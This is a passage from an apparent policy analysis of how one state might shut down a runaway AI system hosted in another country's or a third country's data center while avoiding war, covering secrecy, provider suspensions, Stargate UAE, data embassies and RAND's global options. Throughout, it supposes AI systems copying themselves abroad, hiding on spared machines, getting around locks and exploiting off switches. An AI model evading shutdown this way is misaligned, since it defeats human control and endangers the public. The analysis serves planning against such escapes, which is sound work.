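All of these participants lived in democracies, and the evidence from other countries is mainly government statements. *Saving face in the cyberspace* (Abramson and Baram, 2024) analyzes how authoritarian Gulf states described cyber intrusions that had become public. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, it found that states used de-escalatory strategies to save face even when they were confident who had attacked them. The study does not measure whether the strategies worked on citizens or rivals. Together with Assad's shifting statements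 and Ahmadinejad's "limited number," it suggests that an authoritarian host may be able to play down a takedown even after the public hears of it. Such a government usually has more control over the news, though it could also use that control to stir up anger.

### The case for acting openly

Secrecy makes it harder for A to show that it faced an emergency. Pausing its own leading AI systems for months would help show this, but A could hardly do so without anyone asking why. Secrecy also keeps useful information from other governments. If the AI system had copied itself to a third country before A acted, officials there would need to know what to look for.

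People who know little about an attack may also assume it caused many casualties. Shandler and his colleagues had a comparison group that saw no news report and answered questions about responding to an attack. Its average support for strikes was 3.33, close to that of people who had watched a report of the deadly conventional attack. A follow-up with 737 people indicated that those without details pictured many casualties. Shandler and colleagues also cite research showing that angry people may favor punishing groups that merely resemble the attacker, so if A kept quiet, B's public might demand action against a country that had done nothing.

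A deniable attack also gives B a reason to respond firmly, because letting it pass may invite others like it. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that retaliating in kind against an inexpensive, deniable operation may do the attacker too little harm to deter another, so the victim may have to escalate. Some governments would find it easier to forgive an act that A had openly described as a single exception.

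Secrets also leak, and a takedown that comes out through a newspaper looks more like sabotage than one that A announced itself. Suppose the chance of serious escalation is 15 percent if A acts openly, 5 percent if the secret holds and 30 percent if it leaks while feelings are still high. With a probability q of such a leak, secrecy is safer when

(1 − q) × 5 + q × 30 < 15,

which means when q is below 40 percent. If 60 people in the two countries know the secret, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in that period, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The figures are invented, but with these ones A should act openly. If only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to about 18 percent and secrecy would be safer.

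Israel's experience suggests that a leak does less harm once people have calmed down. But A cannot be sure of controlling when a leak happens, and its own leaders may eventually want credit. The Los Angeles Times article *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018) suggests that Israel may have admitted the strike because of Olmert's coming memoir, or to warn Iran.

Some takedowns would be impossible to hide, as the many complaints after the strikes on Yandex suggest. Customers of a large cloud provider would notice an outage within minutes and ask what caused it. The two governments could still hide who was responsible, but each engineer who examined the machines might reveal it. Secrecy is most practical for a network intrusion that stops one program without disrupting other customers.

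### A private explanation and an agreed public account

As a middle course, A could explain the takedown privately to B's government, share its evidence, and agree with B on what both will say in public. B's ministers would then get an explanation, which they would not if A stayed silent, and they would not have to defend their restraint to an angry parliament.

Pakistan's government took a similar approach to American drone strikes on its territory. According to a 2008 American embassy cable that WikiLeaks later published, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani said, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." A host can thus tolerate a foreign operation in private while condemning it in public. However, the strikes were aimed at militants, some of whom were also attacking Pakistan, and took nothing from the Pakistani army. B might be much less willing to tolerate an attack on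 a building that its army used.

Such arrangements make it harder for the public to hold governments accountable. For years, neither Washington nor Islamabad answered openly for civilians the drones had killed. As Lawfare points out, Israel has never published a legal justification for its strike on the Syrian reactor, so nobody can test its reasoning or hold it to the same rule next time. After a secret takedown, B's citizens might never learn that a company in their country had lost control of a dangerous AI system. They then couldn't judge whether A had been right to act or whether their own regulators had failed.

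Secrecy might also make takedowns more common. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson warns that collusion creates a moral hazard, because intervening is less risky for a state that expects its rival to keep quiet. If B had covered up one takedown, A might carry out the next on weaker evidence.

The two governments' public statements affect these drawbacks. If they blame a cooling failure, the operator's engineers will know this is false, and other tenants may spend money guarding against the wrong problem. Under rules like those planned in Britain, the operator would also have to report the incident to regulators, so B would have to tell the regulators what really happened or allow a false report. The governments could instead say that a security incident forced the shutdown of certain machines and that B is in contact with other governments about it. This would be incomplete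 but true, so neither government would have to admit to a lie if the rest came out later.

B's ministers could also brief a parliamentary committee in closed session and agree with A to publish the evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year. They would need to decide in advance what to say if the story leaked sooner. Otherwise they would face two scandals, the foreign intrusion and their own concealment of it, and they might see a harsh response to A as the easiest way to survive both.

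## When the data center stands in a third country

A and B can agree on what to tell the public only if no other government has a stake in the data center, and often several do. A data center may stand in one country and run another country's AI project, while being operated by an American company and using chips licensed by the United States. Disabling it could harm governments that A has no dispute with. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, they damaged an American company's machines on Emirati and Bahraini soil.

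### Stargate UAE

The best-known overseas AI campus is under construction in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles, the largest such campus outside the United States. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia supplies the chips. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes that phase as almost finished.

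The Emirati government would probably see an attack on the campus as more than an attack on a private business. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. That is a supplier's promise, but Emirati institutions are already planning to use American AI. In November 2026 the state oil company agreed to use OpenAI's software to help plan drilling, transport and sales (UA.News, *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję*, 2026), though that work need not run at Stargate UAE.

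The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the rest of the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. If they do, a takedown at a commercial site would be less likely to stop military work by accident.

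Washington has published some of the conditions for this. The computing is reserved for big American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and the two governments promised to tighten checks on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making those requirements public.

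A July 2026 rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), went further by allowing Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones to receive advanced chips without a license. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. If these two have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep this status, but the rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. Mondaq notes that companies headquartered in China still need a license for such chips, even if they are in the UAE.

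These conditions govern who may buy and use the chips. They do not appear to settle who may order a running AI system to stop, or what happens if the US and UAE governments disagree. Export controls are also a poor emergency tool, because withdrawing a license blocks future shipments but does not stop chips that are already installed.

Similar arrangements exist elsewhere, and the United States is sometimes the host. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. An American government that claimed a right to disable dangerous AI systems abroad would have to consider what the UAE might claim about those sites.

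### What Brookings worries about

In a study funded by Google's charitable arm, Brookings examines overseas AI data centers from the American perspective. Spies or saboteurs could steal model weights or gain covert access. Hosts could use their laws to interfere, or exploit American dependence on their data centers during a dispute. Enemies could also attack the buildings, and no agreement with a host can guarantee their safety.

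American dependence on AI sites abroad matters most for a takedown. Brookings compares it with American reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and suggests that the United States might have to make new commitments to defend those sites. Brookings notes that the comparison is imperfect because AI sites are unlikely to become as concentrated as chip manufacturing. But if the United States promised to defend a Gulf campus, a state that disabled machines there would have to consider how American forces might respond, as well as the host's.

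A country can limit the danger by keeping its most important work at home. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends keeping the most advanced AI training in the United States and its closest allies, and providing less powerful computing to other partners. Under that policy, America's most capable AI systems would seldom be in the Gulf, though another country might run its own there if it had nowhere else to do so.

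### An American-run site and another country's AI project

Suppose B is a Gulf state, and an American company runs the data center there. State C, which has no large data centers of its own, rents several halls in it for its national AI project. B's army still keeps its fuel and ammunition software in the building. C loses control of its AI system, and A, a rival of C, breaks into the network and halts the system, but B's logistics software goes down too.

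| Government | What it loses | What it can find out first | What others would expect it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the host | Military logistics and its reputation as a safe location | Whether anyone entered or attacked the building | Protest, investigate and perhaps go on alert |
| C, the tenant | Its AI project, perhaps for good | What the AI system was doing before it stopped | Demand an explanation and perhaps retaliate |
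| United States | An American company's business and trust in American technology | What the operator's records show | Support the company and reassure B |

Several parties now hold the evidence that could support A's explanation. B may need C's records to confirm that the AI system was copying itself, but those records would also prove that C had lost control of it. The American company could supply network records, unless C had encrypted its traffic or hidden it from the operator. B's ministers could therefore have less evidence about the cause of the outage than the other two governments, even though they may be the most alarmed by it.

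The three governments might also suspect different culprits. C would suspect its rival, A. Officials in Washington might suspect Iran, which has threatened such sites before, and B might wonder about the American company, whose engineers already had access. A would need to give all three the same explanation at about the same time. Otherwise, they might compare accounts and conclude that A was lying to at least one of them.

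C's legal complaint would be weaker than B's in one respect, because the data center is outside C's territory. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says that a state can also violate another's sovereignty by interfering with inherently governmental functions. C could make that argument if the AI project ran C's tax system or border controls, but the argument would be much weaker if the project were an experimental chatbot.

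If the United States is the acting state, it might not need to break in, because it could ask or order the American company to stop serving C. But every other foreign customer would see how easily Washington could do the same to them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the campus as the first of several such partnerships with foreign governments, so the lost trust could be damaging. Washington's willingness to accept that damage would be some evidence of a real emergency, though weaker evidence if C was a serious competitor.

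### When a company cuts off a customer

For a host, a suspension differs from an intrusion because the company uses access it already has, so B's investigators will not find a foreign intruder. The customer also usually learns quickly who cut it off and can complain, negotiate or sue. But the company can't stop machines that C owns and runs itself, or copies of the AI system hosted by another provider.

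Microsoft has been involved in three disputes of this kind, none about dangerous AI. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft holds about 49 percent. Days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services. Nayara said neither American nor Indian law required this, accused Microsoft of "corporate overreach" and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, about a week after suspending them. India's foreign ministry had already said the country did not recognize unilateral sanctions, but the dispute stayed between the two companies and the court.

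In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to Just Security, the unit had reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, where it also ran an OpenAI language model. Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. In making the decision, it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. An Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities.

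This is close to the case of B and C, because an American company cut off one country's armed forces from machines in another. The cutoff caused a public argument but no crisis. But Israel is a close American partner and had time to prepare. *The Guardian*, which had exposed the arrangement in August, reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A runaway AI system with that much notice might also move elsewhere.

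Accounts of the third dispute differ. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had switched to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said that it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process. These versions could both be true if the court agreed to remove Khan's account to keep the rest, but the public record doesn't establish who made the decision. That October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

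The customers in these disputes responded by suing, publicly playing down the loss or changing supplier. That is encouraging for a government that wants to stop an AI system through its provider. But Nayara only lost office software for a week, and Khan only lost an email account. A state that lost its main AI project might respond very differently, especially if it thought the provider's home government had ordered the cutoff.

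### The European debate

European governments have begun to plan for that possibility. In April 2025, shortly before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft tried to reassure them by promising to fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. The promise protects customers from political pressure, but in an AI emergency, fighting the order could use up the hours in which a suspension would work, unless Microsoft had agreed to an exception beforehand.

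The argument about suspension overlaps with an older one about data, because a foreign government may be able to order a provider to hand over data as well as to switch off a service. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports that in November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter foreign objections to the act. He also criticized a French security certificate and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which he said shut American companies out of sensitive projects. The European Commission replied that its proposal balanced sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

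The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports DigiD, the login system Dutch residents use for taxes, pensions and health care. The government confirmed the decision in October 2026. No public evidence suggests that American authorities had sought DigiD's data, or that either company had mishandled any of it. If the possibility of foreign control was enough for an American ally to block a sale, an actual shutdown would probably lead many governments to look for other suppliers, even if the shutdown was justified.

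### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of computers that a state keeps in another country under its own legal control. Estonia, which puts most of its public services online, wanted copies of its records to survive an attack on its territory. At first, its diplomats carried hard drives to Estonian embassies. ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* quotes an Estonian official, Allan Allmere, who says Estonia chose Luxembourg partly because small countries are more flexible and partly because Luxembourg's data centers had the highest reliability rating. The two governments signed an agreement in 2017, and Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019. Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part of the data center without its approval.

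The arrangement gives Estonia more protection than an ordinary cloud contract. Gartner analyst Daniel Nieto told ITPro that a true data embassy has "the same statutory diplomatic immunity and inviolability as a physical embassy." A treaty binds only the states that sign it, so A would not break the Luxembourg agreement by hacking the site. But the hack would still interfere with Estonian government functions on Luxembourg's territory, and both governments could complain.

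An outage in Luxembourg might also alarm Estonia, even if every service at home still worked, because it could look like preparation for an attack on Estonia. The copies are there in case Estonia's own systems fail, so an enemy planning to destroy those systems would have a reason to disable the copies first.

The same protection makes it harder for the host itself to disable a system. If a dangerous AI system ran inside a data embassy, Luxembourg's police would need consent to enter and switch it off. The 1963 convention on consulates offers a possible model for an exception, because it lets the host assume consent in case of fire or another disaster that needs prompt action. The 1961 convention on embassies has no such rule. A data embassy agreement could include the consular rule and state that it covers loss of control of an AI system.

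So far this is mostly a future problem, because government registers are unlikely to cause an AI emergency. But G42 now offers a service called Digital Embassies, which would run other countries' AI work under those countries' laws, wherever the machines are. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes the plan as part of G42's effort to find customers for its huge data centers. Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* reports that the UAE and India discussed data embassies in January 2026. If a country such as India accepted, its AI project in Abu Dhabi could look much like C's.

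Hosts have reason to hesitate over running sensitive work they aren't allowed to see, which Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, calls "a big ask." Customers have doubts too. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* warns that poorer countries may be buying a new form of dependence presented as sovereignty. A legal right to control an AI system would be of limited use to C if a foreign company could still cut off access.

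### Whether distance from the rival helps

Putting the AI project in a third country makes some kinds of escalation less likely. A has not attacked C's territory, and C's power grid and army bases are untouched. C's leaders can describe the loss as a commercial dispute or a technical failure abroad. Carson's history of secret wars applies better here than in the case of A and B, because the rivals he studied mostly confined their fighting to other countries' territory.

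The gain may be small if A acts without permission, because it now has more governments to anger. Suppose the chance of a serious response is 20 percent if A disables the AI system on C's soil. In B, C's chance of responding falls to 8 percent, but B has a 6 percent chance and the United States 5 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one responds is

1 − 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.95,

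or about 18 percent. If American troops are stationed beside the site, as they are near Stargate UAE, the American figure might be 15 percent, and the total would rise to about 26. The figures are invented, and close partners such as the United States and the UAE would probably decide together. That would make it less likely that anyone responds, but a response would then come from both.

A third-country site also gives A more parties to ask for help. If C refuses to stop its AI system, A can take its evidence to B, which controls the territory, or to the American company, which controls the accounts. If both agreed to a suspension, and the chances of B and the United States responding fell to 1 percent each, the total chance of a response would be about 10 percent, half the figure for acting on C's soil. This estimate assumes that C's anger would stay the same when it learned that its host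 and supplier had helped its rival.

B would take a real risk by agreeing, because C might accuse it of breaking a promise to protect foreign tenants, and other tenants might leave. B could reduce that risk by putting an emergency clause in every tenant's contract that states the evidence B would require and the narrowest shutdown it would allow. C would then know before moving in that B might stop its AI system, and could decide whether to build somewhere else.

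## How a shutdown could show limited intent

If nobody in B will stop the AI system, A may decide to act alone. A can't control what B's ministers believe, but it can choose an operation whose limits they can check. Each limit either gives the AI system a better chance of surviving or requires A to give up something it values.

### What A stops and what it leaves running

The narrowest operation stops one AI system and leaves every other machine in the building unaffected. B's engineers could confirm this within hours by listing what had failed. A state that wanted to damage B's computing in general would gain little from such a narrow operation. But A has to know exactly where the AI system is running, and any copy it overlooks will keep running.

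Sparing the army and the emergency services matters most in the first hour. Suppose B sees a 1 in 10 chance that the outage is the start of an attack, and then finds that its fuel and ammunition software still works. If the software is ten times as likely to be working without an attack as with one, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 percent, well under the 1 in 21 at which B should go on alert in the earlier example. Even a factor of three would bring it below that threshold. These figures are invented, like the others in this example, but an invader would have a strong reason to disable the enemy's supply system.

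The AI system could also be hidden on the machines that A spares. If each spared tenant has a 3 percent chance of holding a copy, and the chances are independent, sparing five tenants leaves about a 14 percent chance that at least one copy survives. Sparing twenty leaves about a 46 percent chance. A could spare only the army, the hospitals and the emergency lines, and ask B to search their machines, but B might refuse or search badly.

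### What B can get back

A reversible operation locks the model's weights instead of deleting them and leaves the machines undamaged. B's engineers can verify that the data is intact, and a government that expects to recover its property has less reason to retaliate. But the AI system could resume if someone in the company, or the system itself, gets around the lock. Suppose that locking rather than deleting raises the chance of this from 5 to 15 percent and lowers the chance of serious escalation from 20 to 10 percent. A should then choose the lock only if escalation would do more harm than the AI system resuming.

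A can also say when the operation will end, by giving either a date or a condition. A date is easy for B to check, but the company, and perhaps the AI system, would then know how long to wait. A condition, such as proof that no copy is still running, is safer for the mission, but A could keep claiming that B hasn't met it.

At the end of the shutdown, A returns control by giving B whatever it needs to unlock the system, explaining how A got in, and withdrawing. B would then know that A couldn't easily repeat the operation by the same route. But A would have no quick way to act if B's company restarted the AI system the next month.

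### What A gives up

If A promptly acknowledges the shutdown, B doesn't have to search for a culprit, but it also knows whom to retaliate against. Giving B evidence it can check may expose A's spies or show the company which of the AI system's activities A can observe.

A gives up the most with a matching pause, in which it stops its own comparable AI systems for as long as B's data center stays down. It loses research time and any services that depend on those systems, and it might also lose its best tools for finding other copies of the runaway AI. A could exempt the systems it needed for the search, but B would want to know what else they were doing.

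### The first hour, the first day and the first week

A's choice of means strongly affects how many of these features it can offer. In the table's scenario, A wants to stop one AI system in the building that also runs B's military logistics.

| Means | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by the provider | One customer's AI system stops and the army's software keeps working | The provider's notice and records identify who ordered the suspension | B argues with A and the provider about when the customer may return |
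| Power cut to the whole site | Backup power takes over, or every tenant goes dark | Engineers find the cause, and officials check whether other sites have failed | Most tenants are running again, and B decides whether the AI system may restart |
| Physical strike | Fire and perhaps deaths, while air defense crews watch for another attack | Officials count casualties and learn whether anything else was hit | The site is still in ruins, and some of the records have burned |

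A suspension ordered by the US government in June 2026 is a partial test of the first row. The government told Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and did not detail the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running.

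Open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and new ones switched to another model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Politicians reacted almost immediately. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, who warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Politico called the order the use of a "kill switch," according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that within a week, a European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners."

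Washington eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

This suspension was reversible, and everyone knew at once who had ordered it. But the government gave the company no detailed reasons in writing, and foreign governments had no end date to rely on. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argued that these fears were overblown because Washington had reacted hastily with the only tool it had. Yet the fears were still driving European policy. The EU had asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models and received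 none. According to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026), some demand reportedly moved to Chinese open-source models.

The case concerned misuse of a commercial product, not loss of control. Many of the loudest complaints came from American allies, who objected to dependence and did not treat the order as the start of an attack. So a suspension may well avoid the worst misreading, but restoring the service is not enough to rebuild trust.

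No comparable case exists for a power cut, which would be a blunt and unreliable method. If the backup power holds, the AI system keeps running and B sees a foreign state tampering with its electricity for no apparent reason. If the backup fails, the army's software stops too, and B loses the most reassuring evidence it could have had in the first hour. The disruption could also spread. Balents notes that grid operators have warned that the power system was never built to absorb the sudden loss of one massive facility. In A's favor, B can usually restore power to undamaged machines, and the machines' stored records should survive.

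A physical strike cannot be reversed. A could hit only one building, admit it and pause its own AI work, but B's air defense crews could not know in the first hour whether a second missile was coming. A strike may also destroy the logs that would have supported A's explanation.

### Vermeer on worldwide measures

Some emergencies might seem too large for any of these means. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He examines only measures that the United States might take quickly, by itself and with global effect. By contrast with the means above, these measures have almost none of the features that would reassure a host.

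One way to disable data centers is with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploded in space could damage electronics and power systems on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. The pulse could therefore ruin a country's power grid and leave the AI's computers intact.

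Vermeer writes that without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, such an operation would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike." He warns that nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partners, might respond in kind. He adds that the damage could leave people less able to fight the AI than before, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If authorities can identify specific targets, he thinks other means would likely work better, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region. This is only weak support for a power cut, because he is comparing it with a nuclear explosion.

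Vermeer also doubts that the Internet could be shut down. An attack on the system that routes traffic would require control of most of the world's largest network providers, many of them outside the United States. Disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because American organizations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many sites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. Physically disconnecting the Internet would require disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links.

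Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the Internet. The shutdown could also disrupt finance, public safety and military systems in every country. Losing its own communications would itself alarm B, and A would have fewer ways to explain what it was doing.

His last option is to release other AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Ideally, he writes, these programs would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but he treats the switch as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. A faces the same problem when it sets an end date, because a limit that reassures governments can also help the rogue AI.

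Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with other countries so that local and national measures are available.

### Whether a saboteur could copy the pattern

The main objection is that a saboteur could imitate these features. It could stop one AI system, spare the army, admit what it had done and promise to hand everything back. This would look to B like a proper emergency shutdown, even though the saboteur had disabled B's best AI program.

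The objection holds for promises and narrow scope, since a saboteur in an AI race may want to stop only one system. It is weaker for features that would take away the lead the saboteur wanted, such as a matching pause.

But A could profit in ways that B can't see. Suppose A copies B's weights and research notes while inside, saving its own researchers three months of work. A could then keep every promise it had made and still gain a large advantage. B's best defense would be records of how much data left the building, from a telecoms company that A had not compromised. A could also leave a hidden foothold or learn from the first takedown how B responds.

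| Feature | How costly it would be to fake | What A and B should settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Cheap if one AI system is the saboteur's only target | How to tell one tenant's machines from another's |
| Sparing military and emergency services | Cheap for a rival in AI, costly for an invader | Which services to protect |
| Reversible effects | Costly if B soon gets a working system back | Who controls the lock |
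| A stated end | Cheap to announce, costly to honor | The test for ending the operation |
| Prompt acknowledgment | Cheap | A channel that B can authenticate |
| Evidence B can check | Costly if A can't reach the records | Which records to keep, and where |
| A matching pause | Costly if inspectors can confirm it | Which of A's systems count, and who inspects them |
| Return of control | Costly unless A keeps a hidden foothold | How B will check that A has left |

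The features that require a sacrifice from the state behind the shutdown mostly take weeks to confirm, so B might be fairly sure on the first morning that no war had begun but still suspect sabotage a month later.

The matching pause needs advance agreement most, because A and B could hardly negotiate inspectors' access to A's most secret laboratories during a crisis. The test for ending the operation needs it almost as much. Anthropic and its own government took 18 days to settle the terms for restoring two models, and A and B would trust each other less. The Decoder reports that Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, in the European debate over that suspension, argued for securing access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. A and B could also use a contract, which would require A to compensate B if A kept B's system locked after the system had passed the agreed test.

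A list of protected services is harder to agree on. A could learn from it where B's most important software runs and exploit that in a war. B might also be tempted to list its leading AI project. B could instead mark machines as protected without saying whose they were, and the two states could cap the number of marked machines. A runaway AI system might still move to those machines if it learned what the marks meant.

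### Separating military and civilian computing

B could also move its army's software to another building, so that taking down the AI system would spare that software even if A had poor information. Balents writes that once a site contributes meaningfully to military activity, keeping commercial and military work together becomes "a liability rather than an efficiency." She describes the Pentagon's next cloud contract as an effort to extend AI into contested environments instead of concentrating it in a few fixed facilities.

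A separate building is not enough, however, if it shares a substation or network link with the first, because cutting that connection could still stop both. B would have to duplicate those connections, and also the staff and spare machines that a commercial provider shares among many customers. European companies facing a similar choice between American and local cloud providers often stay with the American ones for their scale, performance and maturity, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. An army that left the shared cloud would probably give up some of the same advantages.

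Even if the army moved out, an enemy or B's own officers might still see the AI building as military. The Lieber Institute's contributors argue that exceptionally powerful computers could qualify as military objectives even if no army is using them, because they could run battlefield simulations. B might be counting on its AI chips as a wartime reserve for that purpose, and would then regard their loss as a military matter. The building that held only the army's work would also be easier to identify as a target in a war.

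Separation would also give A less reason to hold back from a takedown, so A might attempt one on weaker evidence. A host that feared this might keep its army's computing in the same building as its best AI system, even though this would make it less secure in a real emergency. And if B's army began using the AI system to plan its fuel and ammunition deliveries, A could not shut down the system without disrupting those deliveries, even if the two were housed separately.
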